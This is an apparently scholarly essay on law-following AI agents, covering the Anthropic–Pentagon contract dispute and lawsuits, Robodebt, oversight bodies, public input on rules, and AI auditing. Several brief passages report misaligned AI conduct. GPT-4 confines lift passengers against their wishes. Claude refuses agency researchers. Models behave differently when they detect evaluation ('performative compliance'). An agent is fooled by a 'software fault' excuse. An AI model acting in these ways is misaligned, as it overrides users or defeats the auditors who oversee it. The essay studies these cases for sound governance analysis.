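Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was "not written to address". For example, US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An agent could combine these purchases into a record of nearly everyone's movements, and the department's lawyers might consider every step legal.

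According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to the principle, telling Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Even a company with good intentions could be slow to answer such a call.

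Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot alter Claude or switch it off once the department or its contractor has a copy. If officials had broken those promises, only Claude's training could have made it refuse.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief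 executive, Dario Amodei, about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it worried about its chain of command (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and that Anthropic was not one.

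The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that act, two to one. The majority found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy and held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had treated what appears to be the same incident as minor, because the Centers for Disease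 Control was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to grant it. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures.

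The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect law-following AI well beyond this contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a supplier can be a risk if it might limit functions the government considers operationally necessary. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might limit such functions by design. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the department had asked only for lawful uses. But if the department alone decides what is lawful, it could treat a model as a supply chain risk for refusing orders the department considers lawful. Anthropic warns in its petition that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

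### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced another term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept the models on its own cloud service, where it can run its safety systems, and said OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

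OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but mostly tie the limits to existing law and policy. The department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its own officials decide what is appropriate. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department can't loosen the limits by rewriting a policy, though it could still interpret them loosely. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that later leaked. But OpenAI controls the cloud service, which gives it a practical way to refuse that Anthropic lacked.

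### What is lawful, and what a supplier may refuse

The phrase "all lawful uses" combines two issues that need different answers.

One question is who decides whether a use is lawful. A supplier has a weak claim to make the final decision. It is unelected, it rarely knows the facts of a secret operation, and it may not see how the government uses its model. The executive has to decide first, and courts can overrule it when a case reaches them. But a contract that permits "all lawful uses" doesn't set a threshold for how likely a use must be to be lawful. If a government department's lawyers approve a use that has a 40 percent chance of being illegal, the contract gives the supplier no obvious way to object.

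The other issue is whether a supplier may refuse uses that everyone agrees are lawful. Such a refusal resembles a compliance officer's decision to be stricter than the statute. It doesn't set a violation threshold, because the agent tolerates no breach of law. Companies can normally choose what they sell, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Even Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who criticised her ruling, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military already depends on.

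That complaint has some merit. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. A supplier should therefore state its limits before the sale, and the buyer should test for unexpected refusals. Anthropic's terms for the department had included the two restrictions from the beginning, so the department could have planned around them or bought another product. The department's ban on its contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic did not make Claude more reliable.

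### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government department used an automated system called Robodebt to identify supposed welfare overpayments, despite doubts about its legality. The system spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while he claimed benefits. Averaging his earnings over the year gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden that amount every fortnight he was unemployed. If he couldn't find old payslips to disprove this, the government sent him a bill.

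Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually checked the results. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them before it had to refund the money. It paid A$112 million more to settle a class action and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Two mothers told a public inquiry, the Royal Commission, about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

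In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the social security legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department draft advice that averaged income could not prove a debt, and the department never had the advice finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, concluded in September 2019 that the practice was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later.

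In 2023, the Royal Commission led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that the cabinet had been given misleading information about the need for legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the scheme, had repeatedly warned her superiors about it, but they could ignore her because the software sent letters whether or not she agreed.

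Robodebt is evidence about how institutions behave. It used simple arithmetic, not an AI agent, and the department could have stopped it at any time. An agent with a threshold of 20 percent that had read the 2014 advice would probably have refused to send the letters. But if it had been told to accept the department's final legal position, it would have sent them all.

### Who outside the department could stop it?

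| Check | When it can act | Whether it can stop the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Before or after deployment | Yes, by law or by withholding money | Depends on the executive to carry out the law and disclose the facts |
| Inspector general | During or after use | No, it can only investigate and report | In many US agencies, the president can remove the inspector |
| Court | Usually once somebody can show harm | Yes, by order | Needs a plaintiff and often defers to officials on national security |
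| Refusal and referral to a named official | Before the action | Yes, until the official approves | Depends on who chooses the official |

A legislature has the best authority to set the threshold, because it wrote the laws the agent would obey or break. It can also hold hearings and demand test results. But Australia's parliament had no Robodebt bill to debate, because the cabinet had heard that none was needed. The TikTok letters also show that a president can leave a statute in force but without effect.

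Inspectors general work inside American agencies but report to both Congress and the agency's head. They can read internal files without waiting for a lawsuit, which would help with secret searches. But their independence is fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. Australia's ombudsman, a similar watchdog, examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not resolve whether averaging was legal. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

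Courts have the power that inspectors lack, but they can find it hard to overrule the executive on security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation and objected to "judicial management" of how the department secures AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

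A government can also avoid a ruling. Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, decided several Robodebt cases against the government from 2017. The government did not appeal, so his unpublished decisions helped only the people in those cases. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in federal court, the government reduced it to zero, which left the judge little to decide. The government did not concede that a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

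Refusal with referral could work much earlier. When the agent predicts a serious breach, it would stop, tell the official who gave the order, and send the facts and its reasons to a person the legislature has named in advance. That person would have to approve or forbid the action in writing and keep the decision for inspectors and courts. This differs from secret whistleblowing because everyone would know the procedure beforehand. In Robodebt, the decisive advice came from a senior lawyer outside the departments that ran the scheme, but nobody obtained it until the fifth year.

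The procedure would need to refer only very serious violations to the official, because an official who got as many questions as the delivery firm's staff might start approving them unread. Soldiers under fire couldn't wait for an answer, so someone would have to clear whole classes of military action in advance. The named official should also be independent of the person whose order the agent refused. In the phone records case, an adviser whom the transport agency appoints and can dismiss would be a poor choice. But even he would have to sign his name before the agent collected any records, and a judge or an inspector could later ask him why he had approved it.

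## Can the power to decide be divided?

An official who reviews an agent's refusals, like the one who would rule on the phone records, has only part of an arbiter's power. Someone else set the threshold at which the agent stops and asks her, and somebody has to check that the agent does stop there.

Setting a violation threshold involves at least six tasks: naming the laws that agents may never violate, writing the threshold for the rest, applying it to a case, hearing complaints, auditing the agents, and revising the threshold when it works badly. Different bodies can do these tasks. A legislature can declare that no agent may alter hours records, but it can't answer the dispatcher's question at six in the morning. The compliance officer can, but she shouldn't also hear a complaint from a cyclist her answer put at risk.

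The risk in dividing the work is that a rule can change its meaning each time one body hands it to another.

### From the rule to the case

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the text of a rule did not settle how to apply it. The researchers put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Passengers mentioned that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and then a couple asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that confinement now risked doing more harm than good.

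The researchers then measured how often readers of the same rule disagree. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and had five openly available models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, one about equality and one about acting solely for humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

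They measure disagreement by entropy, D = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If four judges think a reply complies and one doesn't, D is about 0.72.

Courts reduce such disagreement partly by sharing methods of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted these methods into 12 instructions for the models acting as judges. One told them to read a rule narrowly, as a textualist would, and another to read it broadly, according to its purpose. They tested each instruction on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The models' disagreement was at or near its highest when they had no instruction. But no instruction reduced disagreement on every rule, and only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit. A transport agency that writes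 a threshold should therefore also say how to read it, and test whether doing so reduces disagreement. For example, models might disagree about whether a firm has "filed" a report when it sends the form or when the agency accepts it.

In a second experiment, the researchers imitated an agency that clarifies a vague statute. One model judged each conversation under all 12 reading instructions, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to bring the 12 verdicts closer together. In one version, the smaller model produced ten rewrites per round and the researchers' program kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model to maximise (1 − β) × agreement + β × similarity. Similarity measures how close the rewrite stays to the original wording, and β sets how much similarity counts. They tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

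| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Rewritten duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
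| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the rewrites with the originals, and most found no substantial change of meaning in these versions. That seems generous, because a model that politely changes the subject when a user praises torture avoids promoting it without opposing it. Readers agree more easily on a rule that requires less. If the transport agency told agents to prevent false log entries, a rewriting program might produce a rule against making false entries, and all 12 readers could then agree that an agent may accept a driver's false entry.

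He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. The conversations they used also came from a chatbot, and agents that take actions may be harder to make consistent. An auditor could still use the method to find ambiguous rules, as long as the agency that wrote them approves any new wording.

### Asking a thousand people

The agency could also ask the public what the rule should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this for a whole constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add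 their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

Software sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. It then estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other accept scores 0.76. If the figures are 98 and 40 percent, it scores only 0.39, even when the first group is large enough that most participants agree. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which gave them 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

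*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which is otherwise favourable to this process, objects that it is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores partly answers this objection, but it protects only minorities large enough to form an opinion group. Lorry drivers and cyclists, who have the most at stake in the delivery firm's threshold, would be too few among 1,002 people to have much effect.

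Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Ordinary people can evidently change a model's behaviour without making it less capable.

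It is less clear that they could set a violation threshold this way. Setting a threshold requires a trade-off, but the participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left the model to make trade-offs between them. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution could not give their chatbot a way to report anything. That was reasonable at the time, but an agent with an email account can report a crime, so the same deletion today would settle a disputed question before anyone had voted on it.

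The public would probably be more useful if the agency asked how serious the violations are. The seriousness scores largely determined what the delivery firm's agent would refuse, and people don't need legal training to have a view on them. The agency could survey a general sample and, separately, drivers and other road users.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical division in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to regulate AI. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice, which would write and enforce detailed rules. The government would measure the results and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

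Suppose the transport agency allowed at most one false correction per 10,000 log entries. One private regulator might require a second clerk to approve corrections, while another might compare them with fuel receipts. If both methods met the limit, hauliers could pick the cheaper one. A ministry that wrote a single procedure for everyone might never discover the cheaper method.

The proposal depends on whether the government can measure the result, which is much harder for false corrections than for crashes. Where it can't, a private regulator could attract clients by being lenient without much risk to its licence.

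California has adopted part of this idea. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements and criteria.

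The state approves the auditors, and the auditors assess AI systems. An early draft had the private bodies certify the systems, but the final law does not provide for certification. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer or deployer has to hire one of the auditors. The state doesn't set a required result either. Prospective auditors propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers them when it decides whom to designate. The law therefore omits both the duty to buy regulation and the government-set target in Hadfield and Clark's design.

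The lawmakers also removed the protection from liability that would have rewarded developers for getting certified. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the law as enacted, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If the delivery firm's agent accepts a false correction and a family is hurt, the firm can tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can decide that the audit proves little.

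A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally and is compulsory. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law, so an audit limited to a city's parking ordinance or federal rules on driving hours may not be covered.

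To register, auditors must describe their procedures and list their certifications, but registration doesn't test their skill, and the agency must state that it doesn't endorse them. Auditors may not audit their own work. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to contest the decision. But the auditor gives the report to the company being audited, and neither law requires anyone to publish it, so someone could complain about an auditor without ever seeing the report.

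Federal policy is less demanding. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### What the auditor has to see

An auditor who receives only the published model specification would have little to audit, because the working threshold depends mostly on training and the deployer's instructions. Kolt and colleagues propose several measures that would help, including a right to see the specification actually in use, the system prompt, and the legal data and design decisions behind a system. They also suggest identifying and registering AI systems so that an outsider who encounters an agent could find out whose it is.

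They would have systems tested for compliance with the law before deployment, with certification and "safety cases", in which a company sets out its evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and companies would report incidents in which a system broke the law. The delivery firm, for example, might report that its agent accepted a batch of log corrections that a clerk later found to be false. Kolt and colleagues also divide the work, looking to academics and civil society groups for evaluations, to developers, deployers and other outside parties for technical changes, and to governments for disclosure and oversight.

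Testing can require many cases. If an agent wrongly accepts one false correction in 100, an auditor who submits 300 of them has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the rate is one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 tests for the same chance. She can automate most of them, but people have to check that the test cases resemble the excuses real drivers make.

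This arithmetic also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts this, citing experiments in which models recognised that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their behaviour. She warns of "performative compliance". An auditor therefore needs a sample of the agent's real logs as well as test results.

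Hernandez Delgado is more optimistic about the institutions. Britain already divides authority over authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund. A manager chooses the investments, a separate trustee looks after the assets, and the Financial Conduct Authority approves the fund beforehand and can suspend it. A regulator could approve an AI agent in the same way and review it again after major retraining. Upstart's experience suggests that developers would resent the wait, so the regulator would need to decide in advance which changes require a full review and which require only a rerun of the tests.

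### Auditors who need the work

The obvious weakness of private auditing is that the company under audit hires the auditor. If she reports too many failures, the company can hire somebody else next year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, they left some factories under the usual system, and for others they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced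 their pollution.

Two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. SB 813 allows a designated auditor to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 allows reasonable payment. Early drafts of AB 1405 also barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it.

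These rules are better than nothing, because they put auditors at risk of removal from a public registry, which pollution auditors in Gujarat rarely had to fear. But assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would remove their reason to please the company, which a ban on conflicts of interest can't do while the company still chooses the auditor. The experiment also concerned smoke and waste water, which a second person can measure again, whereas an AI agent can be re-audited only if the developer keeps the old version and its logs.

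### Blame and cost

Dividing the work also lets each party blame another. After a crash, the delivery firm could point to the developer, the developer to the transport agency's rule, and the agency to an auditor who found nothing wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It is a serious objection, and Boeing's delegated certification shows that a crucial fact can get lost between a company and its regulator.

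A single arbiter wouldn't necessarily be easier to hold responsible, though. When a developer sets the threshold alone, outsiders often can't tell whether a bad decision came from the written rule, the examples or the graders. A divided system can make this clearer if each body must record its decision and pass the record on. The family should also be able to claim from the delivery firm first and leave the firm to recover a share from whoever else was at fault. Otherwise the family would have to work out how the whole system operates before suing.

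Cost is harder to deal with. If an audit costs $20,000, a firm with 200 vans pays $100 per van, while a haulier with three vans pays nearly $6,700 per van. Auditors will also pass on their own costs. California's agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If the final law costs the same and fees from 200 registered auditors cover the full amount, each auditor would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year.

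Auditing the model once for all its users would help most. A small haulier that keeps the approved settings would need only an occasional spot check, and a firm that wants special settings would pay for the extra tests. SB 813 moves toward this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already obtained under similar requirements. With one audit per model, large developers would pay most of the cost and spread it across their customers. A small developer would still face a high cost per customer, so a public fund might have to pay for part of its audit.

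### One divided arrangement, step by step

Suppose the delivery firm's legislature divides the six tasks as follows. The details are invented, but most of the parts already exist somewhere.

| Task | Who decides | Who can challenge the decision, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Naming laws that allow no tolerance | The legislature | Voters at an election; anyone affected, in court, if the law is unconstitutional |
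| Writing the threshold | The transport agency for reports and hours, the city for parking | Anyone, during public comment; a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the body's powers |
| Applying it to a case | The agent, or the compliance officer when the agent is unsure | Dispatchers and drivers, to the compliance officer and then the complaints office |
| Hearing complaints | An independent complaints office | The person who complained, the firm or the developer, in court |
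| Auditing | An auditor whom the agency picks at random and pays from a fund | The firm or developer, by requesting a second audit; anyone can report misconduct |
| Revising | The body that wrote the threshold | Anyone can petition for a change; the legislature can overrule the result |

The legislature prohibits agents from falsifying hours records, whatever the reason or the chance of a fine. The transport agency keeps its five-day allowance for late reports but limits each firm to three a year. The city permits unloading stops of up to five minutes, except in bus lanes and near schools. The developer trains its model to look up and follow these rules. The firm can set its own agent to be stricter but not more lenient.

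On Monday the dispatcher asks for the two-minute stop, and the agent schedules it because the city permits it. The agent files the report four days late and marks it as the firm's second late report this year. It refuses to alter the hours records. The dispatcher appeals to the compliance officer, who can't overrule the agent, because the legislature has left her no discretion.

Then a driver asks to correct an entry in his log, for the third time this month. The agency's rule requires the agent to refer repeated corrections to a person. The compliance officer accepts his explanation, and the agent records the change beside the original entry. If she had rejected it, he could have taken his fuel receipts to the complaints office.

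Two days later he falls asleep at the wheel and injures a family. They sue the firm for damages and ask the complaints office to examine how the firm handles corrections. The office can demand the logs. It finds that the compliance officer has approved every correction in the past year, usually within a minute, and orders the firm to check receipts. The firm may appeal to a court, but it has to follow the order in the meantime.

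Meanwhile, the auditor has found that the model stops counting a driver's corrections if he describes them as a software fault. She reports this to the agency and the developer on the same day, and the agency publishes a summary that omits the wording that misleads the model. The developer has 30 days to fix the model or ask for a second audit. After the fix, the auditor repeats the old tests and adds new excuses, because the developer may have taught the model to reject only the one she found.

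At the end of the year, the agency compares late reports with crashes. Firms that filed on the fourth or fifth day had more tired drivers, so the agency proposes a two-day limit. Hauliers object that their customers often send the paperwork late. The agency keeps the five-day limit for reports that depend on a customer's paperwork and explains why. The developer then updates the rule that its agents look up.

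In some cases, two authorities' rules will still conflict. If a driver feels faint, the agency's safety rules forbid him to continue, but he may need to stop in a bus lane, where the city forbids stopping. The legislature should decide in advance that immediate danger to a person takes priority, and require the agent to tell both authorities what it did. If the transport agency itself used the agent, the legislature would have to let a body outside the agency's control set the threshold and pay the auditor.
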